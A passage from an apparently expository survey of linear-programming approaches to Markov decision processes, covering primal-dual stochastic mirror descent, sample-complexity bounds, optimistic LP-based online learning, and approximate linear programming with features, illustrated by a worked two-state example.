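| Flow residual | Largest difference between the two sides of a flow constraint | 0 | 0.05 |
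| Worst Bellman violation | Largest amount by which the right side of a Bellman inequality exceeds the left | 0 | 0 |
| Duality gap | Objective of the value LP minus objective of the occupancy LP | 0 | 1.9 − 1.9 = 0 |
| Return of the extracted policy | Solve the linear equations for V^π and take (1−γ) times its average over starting states | Equal to both objectives | 1.8 from μ, 1 from V |

The faulty pair has no duality gap, yet neither of its solutions is optimal. The gap is a valid bound only if both solutions satisfy their constraints, and here the occupancies violate theirs by putting too little weight on state 1 and too much on the better state 2. Each unit of flow error changes the objective by the value of the state where it occurs, so the objective overstates the return by 0.05 × 20 − 0.05 × 18 = 0.1. State values grow like 1/(1−γ), so a solver tolerance that is harmless at γ =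 0.9 may be too loose at γ = 0.999.

If the worst Bellman violation is δ, adding δ/(1−γ) to every state value restores all the inequalities and raises the objective by δ. For example, the values (17.9, 19.9) have an objective of 1.79 and a worst violation of 0.01, so no policy can have a normalised return above 1.79 + 0.01 = 1.8.

The extracted policy should be evaluated separately because it is what the agent will run. If it comes from occupancies that satisfy the flow constraints, its return must match the objective, so a mismatch indicates a coding error or a flow residual. A greedy policy's return can be much lower than the objective, as the return of 1 in the table shows.

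A solution can pass all four checks and still have wrong values in states with zero weight. When the agent starts in state 2, the solution V = (22, 20) with μ(2,stay) = 1 has no residual, violation or gap, and its greedy policy earns the correct return of 2. The error appears only when V is compared with V^π state by state. In state 1, V is 22, but the greedy policy earns 10.

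## Solving the linear program from sampled transitions

A linear programming solver needs every transition probability before it starts, but a learner with a generative model has only sampled next states. The learner could estimate the whole transition table from samples and solve the program for the estimated model. Primal-dual methods instead search for the saddle point of the Lagrangian without estimating the table, adjusting V and μ after every sampled transition.

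### Why one transition is enough

The Lagrangian L(V,μ) from the previous section is bilinear, meaning it is linear in V for fixed μ and in μ for fixed V. The transition probabilities appear only as weights in an average over next states, so the value of one sampled next state can replace that average as a noisy but unbiased estimate.

Single sampled transitions give a biased estimate of the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation for state values, because the equation takes a maximum over averages. Suppose two actions each lead to a next state worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. Both actions are worth 5, but if each is sampled once, the larger sample averages 7.5. Q-learning avoids this bias by storing action values and taking the maximum over the stored values at the sampled next state.

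The saddle-point search needs the gradients of L with respect to V and μ. The gradient with respect to V(s) is the flow into state s minus the occupancy of s, so it is zero when the flow constraint holds. The gradient with respect to μ(s,a) is r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s), the amount by which V violates the Bellman inequality for that state-action pair.

### Stochastic mirror descent

Jin and Sidford (2020), in *Efficiently Solving MDPs with Stochastic Mirror Descent*, restrict V to a box, in which every value lies between −2M and 2M, and μ to the simplex, the set of non-negative weights that sum to 1. M is an upper bound on the size of the optimal values. For rewards between 0 and 1 it is 1/(1−γ), and for the two-state example, where rewards reach 2, it is 20. With n states and m actions, each round of the algorithm goes as follows:

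1. Draw a pair (s,a) from the current μ, a next state s′ from the simulator and a starting state s₀ from μ₀. The estimated gradient for V has 1−γ at s₀, plus γ at s′, minus 1 at s.
2. Draw a second pair uniformly from all nm pairs, and a next state for it. The estimated gradient for μ is nm × [r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s)] at that pair and zero elsewhere. The factor nm makes up for drawing each pair only once in nm rounds.
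3. Subtract a step size times the first estimate from V, and clip any value that leaves the box.
4. Multiply the sampled entry of μ by the exponential of a step size times the second estimate, then divide all entries by their new sum.

After T rounds, the algorithm returns the averages of all the V's and all the μ's.

The table shows the possible estimates for the two-state example at V = 0 and μ = 0.25 for every pair.

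| Sampled pair | Next state | Estimate for V(1), V(2) | Estimate for μ at that pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 1 | 0, 0 | 4 |
| 1, move | 2 | −0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
| 2, stay | 2 | 0.1, −0.1 | 8 |
| 2, move | 1 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.05, −0.05 | |

The average gradient for V matches the true flow errors. State 1 receives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 and state 2 receives 0.45, while both have occupancy 0.5. For μ, each pair is sampled a quarter of the time, so the average gradient is 1 for staying in state 1, 2 for staying in state 2 and zero for the other two pairs. These values equal the rewards, as they should when V = 0.

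If both step sizes are 0.05 and the μ side draws (2,stay), the entry for that pair grows by a factor of e^0.4, about 1.49, from 0.25 to 0.373. Dividing by the new sum of the entries, 1.123, leaves 0.332 on (2,stay) and 0.223 on each of the other pairs. If the V side draws (2,move), V(1) falls to −0.05 and V(2) rises to 0.05. Raising V(2) slightly reduces the weight that later μ updates give to every pair in state 2. Without this correction, all the weight would drift to (2,stay), which has the highest reward, even though the agent must first take a step to reach state 2.

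Mirror descent takes gradient steps using a measure of distance suited to the set being optimized over. For V, Jin and Sidford use Euclidean distance, which gives the subtraction in step 3. For μ, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which gives the multiplication in step 4. Multiplicative steps keep every weight positive. They also suit large problems, because the divergence of any distribution from the uniform one is at most log(nm).

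### Why the algorithm returns averages

The last V and μ can be poor even after a long run. To see why, suppose only two pairs of the example have positive weight, x on (1,move) and 1−x on (2,stay), and let d = V(2) − V(1). The Lagrangian then simplifies to

L = 1.8 + (x − 0.1)(d − 2)

The saddle point is x = 0.1 and d = 2. The μ update raises x whenever d is above 2, and the V update lowers d whenever x is above 0.1, so the pair (x, d) circles the saddle point. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1 for both updates, each step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √1.01. Starting 0.05 away, at x = 0.15 and d = 2, the pair completes a circle in about 63 steps and ends 0.068 away.

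The average of those 63 points is within 0.003 of the saddle point. Each step changes d by −0.1 × (x − 0.1), so the errors in x add up to the net change in d divided by −0.1, and that net change is almost zero after a full circle. In a real run, cycling makes the duality gap for the latest V and μ keep rising and falling while the gap for their averages shrinks. Some newer methods guarantee a good final iterate. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) presents one for problems with cost limits, where the multipliers can oscillate in the same way.

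The general proof also relies on L being linear in each side's variables, which makes the gap of the averages equal to the sum of the two sides' average regrets. A side's regret is how much better it would have done with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Larger steps move away from a bad start faster but increase the effect of noise. Jin and Sidford balance the two with step sizes proportional to the target gap ε, so the number of rounds grows as 1/ε².

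The constants are large. If we halve the rewards in the example so that they fit between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees an expected gap of 0.01 only after more than a billion rounds, although four queries would reveal the whole model because it is deterministic. The theorem is useful for understanding how the number of rounds scales with the size of the problem, but it is a poor guide to how long a particular run should be.

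### From a small gap to a good policy

The averaged μ usually violates the flow constraints, so it is not the occupancy measure of any policy. The policy π extracted from it has somewhat different occupancies and a different return. Jin and Sidford bound the difference in three steps, starting from their definition of the gap:

Gap(V,μ) = max_μ′ L(V,μ′) − min_V′ L(V′,μ)

Here μ′ ranges over the simplex and V′ over the box. Suppose the gap is at most ε.

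First, the flow errors must be small. L(V′,μ) equals the reward under μ plus the sum of V′(s) times the flow error at s. It is smallest when each V′(s) is −2M or 2M, with the sign opposite to that of the flow error, and it then equals the reward minus 2M times the total absolute flow error. At the optimal values, L differs from the reward by at most M times that total. L at the optimal values therefore exceeds its minimum by at least M times the total error. This gap is at most ε, so the total error is at most ε/M.

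Second, if the flow errors are small, the state weights in μ are close to the true occupancies of π. An error made at one step carries over to later steps with weights γ, γ², and so on, so the total difference is at most ε/(M(1−γ)). With M = 1/(1−γ), this is ε.

Third, the loss in normalised return has three parts, each at most ε. The first is the average slack under μ. The second comes from multiplying flow errors by optimal values, which gives at most M × ε/M = ε. The third comes from counting rewards at the wrong occupancies. The policy therefore loses at most 3ε in normalised return, or 3ε/(1−γ) in ordinary discounted return.

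This gap is a stricter test than the difference between the two programs' objectives. That difference is zero for the faulty pair V = (19, 20) with μ(1,move) = 0.05 and μ(2,stay) = 0.95, since both objectives are 1.9. But μ has flow errors of 0.05 and −0.05, so minimising L over values between −40 and 40 lowers it to 1.9 − 40 × 0.1 = −2.1. The gap is therefore 1.9 − (−2.1) = 4, which shows that the pair is faulty.

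The extracted policy is always randomised, because multiplicative updates never bring a weight to exactly zero. Jin and Sidford leave open how to get a deterministic policy directly.

### Choosing the bounds on the values

The box has to be wide enough to penalise flow errors. Suppose the values in the two-state example must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Putting all the weight on (2,stay) gives a reward of 2 and creates flow errors of 0.1 and −0.1, for which the penalty is at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The reported optimum is then 1.9, above the true 1.8, and μ has no weight in state 1, where the agent starts, so the extracted policy is arbitrary there. The signs of this failure are values stuck at the edges of the box and flow errors that do not shrink with more samples.

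A limit of 10 works even though the optimal values are 18 and 20, because adding the same constant to every state value leaves L unchanged when μ sums to 1. Only the difference of 2 between the states matters, so the values (−1, 1) work as well as (18, 20). A limit of exactly 1 allows these values, but putting all the weight on (2,stay) then also gives 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, because the penalty exactly cancels the gain. Jin and Sidford's box rules out such ties by using 2M instead of M.

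Each V update adds 1−γ and γ and subtracts 1, so the sum of the values stays constant unless clipping changes it. A run that starts from zero therefore approaches (−1, 1). These values give the correct greedy policy, but they are not V*. Their largest Bellman violation is 1.9, and adding 1.9/(1−γ) = 19 to both values gives V* = (18, 20).

A box that is too wide is safe but increases the number of samples in the bound, because the noise in the μ estimates grows with the square of the limit. Doubling the limit quadruples that number.

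### How many samples discounted problems need

Chen and Wang's 2016 method used Euclidean steps for both sides and drew state-action pairs uniformly. *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* replaced the Euclidean steps for μ with multiplicative ones in 2017. The new method also draws pairs from its current policy, so it samples promising actions more often, and it divides each estimate by the probability of the draw to keep it unbiased. These corrected estimates become arbitrarily noisy as the probability of a poor action approaches zero, so the standard convergence proof fails and Mengdi Wang, the paper's author, had to write a new one.

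The table gives the number of transitions needed to find a policy whose discounted return is within ε of the best, assuming rewards between 0 and 1 and omitting logarithmic factors.

| Method | Transitions | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Wang | n^4.5 m/ε², dependence on γ not shown | none |
| *Randomized Linear Programming* | n³m/((1−γ)⁶ε²) | none |
| *Randomized Linear Programming* | τ⁴nm/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | every policy visits all states |
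| Jin and Sidford | nm/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | none |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning | nm/((1−γ)³ε²) | none |

The factor τ measures how unevenly policies can spread their time over the states. Jin and Sidford's main advance was to remove it. They report that Ching-An Cheng and colleagues independently reached the same rate in 2020 by treating the problem as online learning.

The bounds in the second and fourth rows differ partly because they use different definitions of success. Wang's general bound is for a policy that is within ε of optimal from every state, whereas Jin and Sidford measure the loss averaged over a given starting distribution. With a uniform start, an average loss of ε/n guarantees a loss of at most ε from each state. Replacing ε with ε/n multiplies a 1/ε² bound by n², which accounts for the two extra powers of n.

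Sampling can also save time when the model is known. If the transition probabilities are stored in binary trees, drawing a next state takes time proportional to log n, and the algorithm can finish without reading the whole table. This helps only when the problem is large. With 10,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the table has a billion entries, and the fourth bound is also a billion, ignoring constant factors.

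No algorithm can improve on nm/((1−γ)³ε²) samples in the worst case. Variance-reduced Q-learning meets this limit, as do some methods that estimate the model first. Belomestny and colleagues explain that variance-reduced Q-learning uses many samples to compute an accurate Bellman update for one reference table, then uses single samples to estimate how the update changes as the current table moves away from the reference. These changes are small, so the estimates have little noise. Jin and Sidford's proof instead bounds the noise in every sample by the square of the box's width, which is probably too pessimistic. Their bound exceeds the limit by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

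Whether a primal-dual method can remove this factor still appears to be open. Lyu, Jiang and Cheung (2025) state in *Efficiently Solving Discounted MDPs with Predictions on Transition Matrices* that none had done so. Their algorithm improves on Jin and Sidford's bound by using a predicted transition matrix, perhaps from an older dataset or a physics simulator, and the gain depends on the prediction's accuracy. Jia and Lan (2026) reach (1−γ)⁻³ with mirror descent in *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, but they build it into value iteration and do not use the linear program's saddle point. The 2026 survey by Belomestny and colleagues presents Jin and Sidford's method for the saddle point and gives no faster one.

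### Average rewards and slow mixing

Without discounting, the number of samples depends on the mixing time t_mix, which is the number of steps after which the distribution over states is close to its long-run limit, under any policy and from any start. Wang (2017), in *Primal-Dual π Learning*, proved a bound of (τ t_mix)² nm/ε² samples for the average reward per step. The method requires that, under every policy, the long-run share of time spent in each state is between 1/(n√τ) and √τ/n.

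This condition is hard to meet when a good policy avoids bad states. Suppose every action in the two-state example has the opposite effect with probability 0.01. The best policy then spends 1% of its time in state 1, which requires τ to be at least 2,500. The mixing time t_mix is 35 steps, set by the policy that chooses "stay" in both states, so the factor (τ t_mix)² is about 7.7 billion. In Jin and Sidford's bound for average rewards, t_mix² nm/ε², the corresponding factor is t_mix², which is 1,225.

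Slow mixing is still a problem. If actions go wrong with probability 0.001, the mixing time rises to 347 steps and its square to about 120,000. In the original deterministic example, an agent that chooses to stay in both states never leaves the one it started in, so neither guarantee applies. Wang expects the method to work well for problems such as autonomous driving, where the effects of earlier actions fade quickly, and possibly poorly for mazes. One practical test is to run the extracted policy for a long time from several states. If its average rewards differ by more than sampling noise, the policy mixes too slowly for a run of that length, and the average from a single run is a poor measure of its quality.

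The best possible dependence on the mixing time is linear. According to Belomestny and colleagues, methods that solve a discounted problem with γ very close to 1 (1−γ proportional to ε/t_mix) achieve it.

### Learning without a simulator

Jin and Sidford's algorithm needs transitions from arbitrary state-action pairs, which an agent in a real environment cannot supply. An alternative is to estimate the transition probabilities from experience, keep a set of models consistent with the data, and solve the occupancy LP over the whole set. The agent follows the policy that does best under the most favourable model in the set. If that model is roughly right, the policy is good. Otherwise, the policy tends to lead the agent to state-action pairs where the model is wrong, and the new data shrink the set.

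*Online Reinforcement Learning in Markov Decision Process Using Linear Programming* (Leon and Etesami, 2023) applies this idea to episodes of L steps. The constraints in its algorithm, UCRL-LP, come from Rosenberg and Mansour (2019), who studied problems where an adversary can change the rewards between episodes.

With an unknown model, the usual flow constraints multiply two unknowns, P and μ, so they are no longer linear. The remedy is to use occupancies of triples, q(s,a,s′), the probability of visiting s, taking a and arriving in s′. Flow conservation then says that the total q of triples arriving in a state equals the total q of triples leaving it, and P does not appear. Both the policy and the model can be read off a solution:

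π(a|s) = Σ_s′ q(s,a,s′) / Σ_a′,s′ q(s,a′,s′)

P(s′|s,a) = q(s,a,s′) / Σ_y q(s,a,y)

The data enter through a limit on how far the model may lie from the observed frequencies P̄. After N visits to a pair, the absolute differences between P and P̄ may add up to at most

radius(s,a) = √( 2k log(TXA/δ) / N )

Here k is the number of possible next states, T is the number of episodes, X and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted probability that the true model ever falls outside the set. Multiplying through by the occupancy of the pair turns this limit into linear constraints with auxiliary variables e(s,a,s′):

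|q(s,a,s′) − P̄(s′|s,a) Σ_y q(s,a,y)| ≤ e(s,a,s′)

Σ_s′ e(s,a,s′) ≤ radius(s,a) Σ_s′ q(s,a,s′)

The objective uses optimistic rewards, equal to the observed average plus a margin that shrinks as 1/√N, up to a maximum of 1.

In a three-step version of the two-state example, with separate copies of the states for each step, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.1, the radius is above 2 for the first 11 visits to a pair, so it excludes no model. If the agent has chosen to stay in state 1 at the first step 100 times and has remained there every time, the radius is 0.68, and the set still contains a model in which staying leads to state 2 with probability 0.34. The linear program uses this model if doing so raises the return, which makes staying look better than it is until more visits rule the model out.

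Solving a linear program after every episode would be slow, so UCRL-LP solves a new one only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. This happens at most about XA log T times. In the example, this is about 120 times in 1,000 episodes. Each program is much larger than one for a known model. With 50 states and 50 actions at every step, it has 125,000 triples and as many auxiliary variables per step, compared with 2,500 occupancies for a known model.

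Regret is the total shortfall in expected reward compared with following the best policy from the first episode. Leon and Etesami prove a bound of LX√(TA) without logarithmic factors, which improves by a factor of √L on UCRL2, an earlier algorithm that also used confidence sets. UCBVI, which adds bonuses to estimated values instead, achieves L√(TXA) but updates its policy every episode. UCRL-LP's bound is larger than UCBVI's by a factor of √X, so with 100 states it requires 100 times as many episodes for the same average shortfall.

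The optimum of the linear program is also useful for monitoring the agent as it learns. As long as the true model and rewards lie within their confidence bounds, this optimum is at least the best achievable return, so the policy's return can improve by at most the difference between the two. If the average return stays above the optimum by more than sampling noise, the true values lie outside the bounds. The environment may be changing, or the code may be miscalculating the confidence radius.

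## Shrinking the linear program with features

The value LP has one unknown per state, which is too many for most practical problems. A network of 20 queues that each hold up to 10 jobs has about 7 × 10²⁰ states. Approximate linear programming replaces the table of values with a weighted sum of d features, which are functions of the state that the user chooses in advance:

V(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θ_dφ_d(s)

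Only the d weights θ remain unknown:

minimise Σ_s c(s) V(s) subject to the Bellman inequalities

The state weights c(s) are positive and sum to 1. Paul Schweitzer and Abraham Seidmann proposed this program in 1985. *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming* (de Farias and Van Roy, 2003) proved the error bounds that later work builds on.

### One feature for two states

Suppose the two-state example has a single feature that equals 1 in both states, so V = (θ, θ). The inequalities for the two "stay" actions become θ ≥ 10 and θ ≥ 20, and those for the two "move" actions become θ ≥ 0. The solution is V = (20, 20), compared with V* = (18, 20). As in the full value LP, every permitted V is an upper bound on V*.

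The greedy policy for these values stays in state 1, because staying appears to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 and moving 18. Its normalised return is 1, whereas moving would give 1.8. The agent should move because state 2 is worth 2 more than state 1, but a constant feature cannot represent that difference for any θ.

The dual program fails for the same reason. With d features, the flow constraints are relaxed to d weighted sums, so the sum over states of φ_i(s) times the flow error must be zero for each feature φ_i. With the constant feature, this requires only that the occupancies sum to 1. The best solution puts all the weight on (2,stay) and gives a return of 2, although the agent starts in state 1.

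If all the constraints hold, the user can detect this failure by simulating the greedy policy and comparing its return with the program's objective, using the starting distribution as state weights and scaling the objective by 1−γ. The optimal return lies between the two. Here the scaled objective is 2 and the greedy policy's return is 1, so there may be a much better policy.

Some features make the program infeasible. If V(1) = w and V(2) = 2w, as in the earlier runaway-weight example, no w satisfies both of the required inequalities, w ≥ 1.8w and 2w ≥ 20. Including a constant feature prevents this, because adding a large enough constant to every value makes all the inequalities hold.

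### The error bound and the state weights

Let ε be the largest error in any state of the combination of features closest to V*. If the features include a constant, de Farias and Van Roy's bound is

Σ_s c(s) |V(s) − V*(s)| ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)

The proof starts with the combination closest to V*. A Bellman update brings it within γε of V*, so the update exceeds the combination by at most (1+γ)ε. Adding the constant (1+γ)ε/(1−γ) to the combination therefore gives a function that satisfies every inequality and is at most 2ε/(1−γ) above V*. Like this function, the program's solution is never below V*, and its weighted average is no higher than the function's, so its weighted average error is no larger.

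In the example, the closest constant is 19 and ε is 1, so the bound is 20. The actual error is 2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. *Efficient Planning in Large MDPs with Weak Linear Function Approximation* (Shariff and Szepesvári, 2020) credits Marek Petrik and Shlomo Zilberstein with showing that the factor 1/(1−γ) can be tight in other problems.

A single ε is a poor measure of error when values vary widely, as they do in a queue whose cost grows with its length. De Farias and Van Roy therefore also divide the error in each state by a positive function u(s), which is a combination of features. The discounted expected value of u at the next state must be at most βu(s) for some β below 1. The bound then uses β in place of γ and is multiplied by the average of u under the state weights. For a queue that grows by at most one job per step, u = length + 20 gives β = 0.945 at γ = 0.9.

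In the full value LP, any positive state weights give V*. With features, the weights determine where the errors fall. Suppose three states in a row never lead to one another and earn 0, 1 and 0 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, their values are 0, 10 and 0, but the features can only represent straight lines. The solution is (0, 10, 20) if state 1 has more weight than state 3, and (20, 10, 0) if it has less.

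*Linear Programming for Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Malek, 2018) describes a second result by de Farias and Van Roy, which suggests how to choose the weights. The greedy policy's loss in normalised return is at most the average error of V under that policy's occupancy measure. In the two-state example, the loss is 0.8 and the average error is 2. The ideal weights are therefore the greedy policy's occupancies, but the greedy policy depends on the weights. *Choosing the Cost Vector of the Linear Programming Approach* (de Farias and Weber) proves that this circular problem has a solution and gives a simpler way to find it when the features divide the states into groups.

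### Dropping, softening and combining constraints

The reduced program still has one constraint per state-action pair. The table shows how changing the constraints affects the example with the constant feature. The greedy policy stays in state 1 in every case.

| Constraints | V in both states |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All except (2,stay) | 10 |
| All four, with an average violation of 0.09 allowed | 19 |
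| Only the average of the two "stay" constraints | 15 |

De Farias and Van Roy proposed sampling the constraints in 2004. Their theorem says that a sample of

(4/η) × [ d log(12/η) + log(2/δ) ]

constraints is enough, with probability 1−δ, for every θ that satisfies the sample to violate at most a share η of all the constraints. The sampling distribution defines this share. The number of states does not appear in the formula. For 10 features, a share of 1% and 95% confidence, about 30,000 constraints are enough.

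Even a small share of violated constraints can cause a large error in V. Without the constraint for (2,stay), V falls to 10, far below V*. Comparing the objective with the simulated return no longer detects the error, because both are now 1. Testing the Bellman inequalities on new state-action pairs does detect it, since (2,stay) violates its inequality by 2 + 9 − 10 = 1.

De Farias and Van Roy's bound on the error in V therefore assumes a large sample in which states appear as often as the optimal policy visits them, and drawing such a sample requires knowing that policy. Lakshminarayanan, Bhatnagar and Szepesvari (2017), in *A Linearly Relaxed Approximate Linear Program for Markov Decision Processes*, note that for any other sampling distribution, the bound grows with the largest ratio between that distribution and the optimal policy's. Dropping constraints can also leave the program unbounded.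 With a full table of values and constraints only for state 2, V(1) can decrease without limit. De Farias and Van Roy prevent this by confining θ to a bounded set, but the error bound then depends on the worst approximation in that set.

Desai, Farias and Moallemi (2012), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, question whether V must lie on one side of V*. Their smoothed program allows constraint violations if their average, weighted by the optimal policy's occupancies, stays within a budget. In the example, a budget of 0.09 gives V = 19, the closest constant to V*. The only violation is 0.1 in state 2, where the optimal policy spends 0.9 of its discounted time. They obtain a more flexible error bound, but the budget again depends on the unknown optimal policy. They also prove a bound for a version with sampled states, though Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that this bound limits the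 error in V but may not limit the loss of the greedy policy.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the original constraints with fewer constraints, each a non-negative combination of the originals. With a constant u, their error bound is 2/(1−γ) times the sum of 2.5ε and a term for how much the new constraints loosen the program. This term stays bounded if the program keeps the constraints of a few states chosen so that every state's feature vector is a non-negative combination of theirs.

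If the features divide the states into d groups, one state from each group is enough. The features 1, s and s² have no small cover, because the feature vectors lie on a parabola and none is a combination of the others. In the example, state 1 alone covers both states. Keeping only its constraints gives V = (10, 10), with errors of 8 and 10 even though ε is 1. The guarantee still holds, since it allows an average error of 90.

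### Choosing actions with core states

Shariff and Szepesvári turn this idea into a method for choosing actions. The method requires a small set of core states whose features cover the features of all other states, and an optimal value function close to some combination of the features. The features don't have to represent the values of other policies.

Each time the agent reaches a state s₀, the method solves a small linear program with constraints only for s₀ and the core states. In the dual, the occupancies at s₀ must sum to 1, so they give the probabilities of the actions there. The expected Q* of the chosen action is at most 20γε/(1−γ) below V*(s₀).

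In the earlier example with the constant feature, let state 2 be the core state and let the agent be in state 1. The method omits the factor (1−γ), so the occupancies sum to 10, with 1 on state 1 and 9 on state 2. Staying in state 1 gives an objective of 1 + 9 × 2 = 19, and moving gives 18, so the agent stays. Staying once loses 18 − 17.2 = 0.8, but the agent repeats the mistake at every later step and earns 10 instead of 18, a loss of 8. Because such losses accumulate, the bound for the whole policy has another factor of 1/(1−γ).

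A second version estimates the next states' features from a simulator. The computation it needs does not depend on the number of states, but the bound is very large. With 10 core states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, it takes about ten billion simulator calls per action to bring the sampling part of the loss in Q* down to 1. Without extra structure, finding the core states also requires checking the features of every state.

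### Features for occupancies

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues instead write the occupancies as a weighted sum of features, μ(s,a) = Σ_i θ_iφ_i(s,a), and extract the policy in the usual way after setting negative entries to zero. If each feature is the occupancy measure of a known policy, a weighted sum can give a better policy than any of them. Suppose the first feature is the occupancy measure of staying in state 1, with a return of 1, and the second is the average of that measure and the best policy's, with a return of 1.4. Giving the first feature weight −1 and the second weight 2 produces exactly the best policy's occupancy measure, with a return of 1.8.

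Most combinations violate some constraints, so the method uses stochastic gradient steps to minimise the average cost plus a penalty of H times the total size of all negative occupancies and flow errors. With H = 1/ε and 1/ε⁴ steps, the extracted policy's average cost is within O(ε) of the smallest value, over all θ, of the policy's cost plus 1/ε times its constraint violations. Ignoring constants, this takes 10,000 steps for ε = 0.1 and 100 million for ε = 0.01.

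This guarantee applies to the policy itself and doesn't require features that represent V*, but it does require a short mixing time under every policy. The user must also be able to compute flow errors efficiently and sample state-action pairs roughly in proportion to the size of their features. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues consider these conditions restrictive, but find the results on a queueing problem promising. *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to discounted problems.

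### Features on both sides

In 2018, Yichen Chen, Lihong Li and Mengdi Wang used features for both V and μ in the saddle-point problem and reported convergence to the optimal policy if the features can represent V* and μ*. In *Faster saddle-point optimization for solving large-scale Markov decision processes* (2019), Bas-Serrano and Neu argue that this realizability condition is not enough.

Their counterexample has three states in a row, with rewards of 1, 0 and 3 from left to right. From either end, the agent returns to the middle. From the middle, it chooses an end and reaches it with probability one half, otherwise staying in place. Always going right is optimal and earns an average of 1 per step, while always going left earns 1/3. The optimal values, up to a constant, are (−1, −1, 1). Suppose this vector is the only value feature and the occupancies are represented by a full table. The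 features can then represent both the optimal values and the optimal occupancies exactly.

The program then has only one flow equation, weighted by the optimal values. Putting all the occupancy on the left state violates the true flow constraints, because the agent must leave that state at every step. But the left and middle states have the same value, so the errors cancel in the weighted equation. The objective is 1, equal to the optimum. Shifting a tiny amount of occupancy to going left from the middle state keeps the objective close to 1, but the extracted policy now goes left and earns 1/3.

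Bas-Serrano and Neu add a coherence condition, which requires the value features to detect every flow error that the occupancy features can produce. Under both conditions, their algorithm's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps, compared with 1/√T for methods that use noisy samples. However, the algorithm needs the full transition matrix to set up the reduced problem. They tested it on chains of 10 and 100 states, using features built from knowledge of the solution. The number of steps it needed did not depend on the chain's length, whereas value iteration needed more steps for the longer chain.

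### When the reduced program is exact

The standard condition for an exact reduced program is the linear MDP assumption, which uses features of state-action pairs:

r(s,a) = Σ_i φ_i(s,a) ρ_i and P(s′|s,a) = Σ_i φ_i(s,a) w_i(s′)

This holds, for example, if each state-action pair is a mixture of d basic cases, each with its own reward and distribution over next states. Every policy's action values are then linear in the features, because r + γPV is linear in them for any V.

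Neu and Okolo (2022), in *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization*, use this structure in the following program, where Q_θ(s,a) = Σ_i θ_iφ_i(s,a):

minimise (1−γ) Σ_s μ₀(s) V(s)

subject to V(s) ≥ Q_θ(s,a) for every s and a

and Q_θ(s,a) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for core pairs only

The feature vector of every state-action pair must be a weighted average of those of the core pairs. In a linear MDP, both sides of the last constraint are linear in the features, so if it holds at the core pairs, it holds at every pair. The two sets of constraints then imply the Bellman inequalities, so V is at least V*. Since V* and Q* also satisfy the constraints, the program is exact.

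The two-state example is a linear MDP with three features: whether the next state is 1, whether it is 2, and the reward. None of the four feature vectors is a weighted average of the others, so all four state-action pairs must be core pairs and the program keeps all its Bellman constraints. A single constant feature would be enough only if every pair had the same reward and next-state distribution.

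Neu and Okolo's algorithm computes values only at sampled states, so it never stores the full V. It returns a randomised policy described by d numbers, so the agent does not need the simulator when it acts. The bound on the number of simulator queries grows as 1/ε⁴, which means that halving the error ε multiplies the bound by 16. Neu and Okolo consider this bound unlikely to be tight, since the lower bound for full tables grows as 1/ε².

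Without the linear MDP assumption, the bound on the loss has three extra terms. The first is the error in representing the final policy's action values. The second is the inherent Bellman error, the largest error in representing a Bellman update of any function in the class. The third measures how badly the core pairs cover the pairs that the optimal policy visits.

Simon Du and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding an ε-optimal policy can take exponentially many simulator queries, even when the features approximate every policy's action values with an error of at most ε. Tor Lattimore and colleagues showed the same year that accepting a loss of order ε√d avoids this exponential growth. Feature methods for logged data make similar assumptions and also need the data to cover the right state-action pairs.

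### Replacing the constraints with a log barrier

Gradient descent cannot handle inequality constraints directly. Lee, Yang and Park (2025), in *Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem*, replace them with a penalty that grows without limit as a constraint's slack approaches zero. Their analysis uses a full table of action values:

minimise Σ ρ(s,a) Q(s,a) − η Σ log[ Q(s,a) − r(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Q(s′,a′) ]

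Here ρ(s,a) is a positive weight for each state-action pair, and the second sum runs over every s, a and next action a′. The search must start at a point where every slack is positive. In the two-state example, any constant above 20 works as a starting point.

At the minimum, η divided by each slack gives dual variables that satisfy the flow constraints exactly, so the duality gap is η times the number of constraints, or 8η in the example. With equal weights of one quarter, Lee and colleagues' bound on the largest error in Q is 8η/0.25 = 32η. The errors are all overestimates, and the smallest difference in Q between two actions is 0.8, so any η below 0.025 gives the correct greedy policy.

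The analysis has two errors. First, each constraint uses the same next action a′ for all next states, which makes it too weak when transitions are random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where only "left" earns 10 or a state where only "right" does. The agent can choose correctly in either state, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the action is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. But each constraint averages 10 and 0, so it requires a value of only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The error bounds therefore apply only to deterministic transitions. Neu and Okolo's program avoids this problem by including V(s) as a separate variable.

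The second error is in Lee and colleagues' theorem that the return of the policy extracted from the dual variables approaches the optimum as η shrinks. The flow constraints give every state-action pair an occupancy of at least ρ(s,a), so the policy keeps choosing bad actions. In the two-state example, it stays in state 1 with probability 0.26 in the limit and earns 16.8 instead of 18.

Lee and colleagues also train neural networks with the barrier instead of the hinge penalties used in other methods. Their loss applies the barrier to each sampled next state separately, so when transitions are random and η is small, it pushes the value of an action towards that of its best possible outcome. They acknowledge that the loss is biased unless transitions are deterministic.

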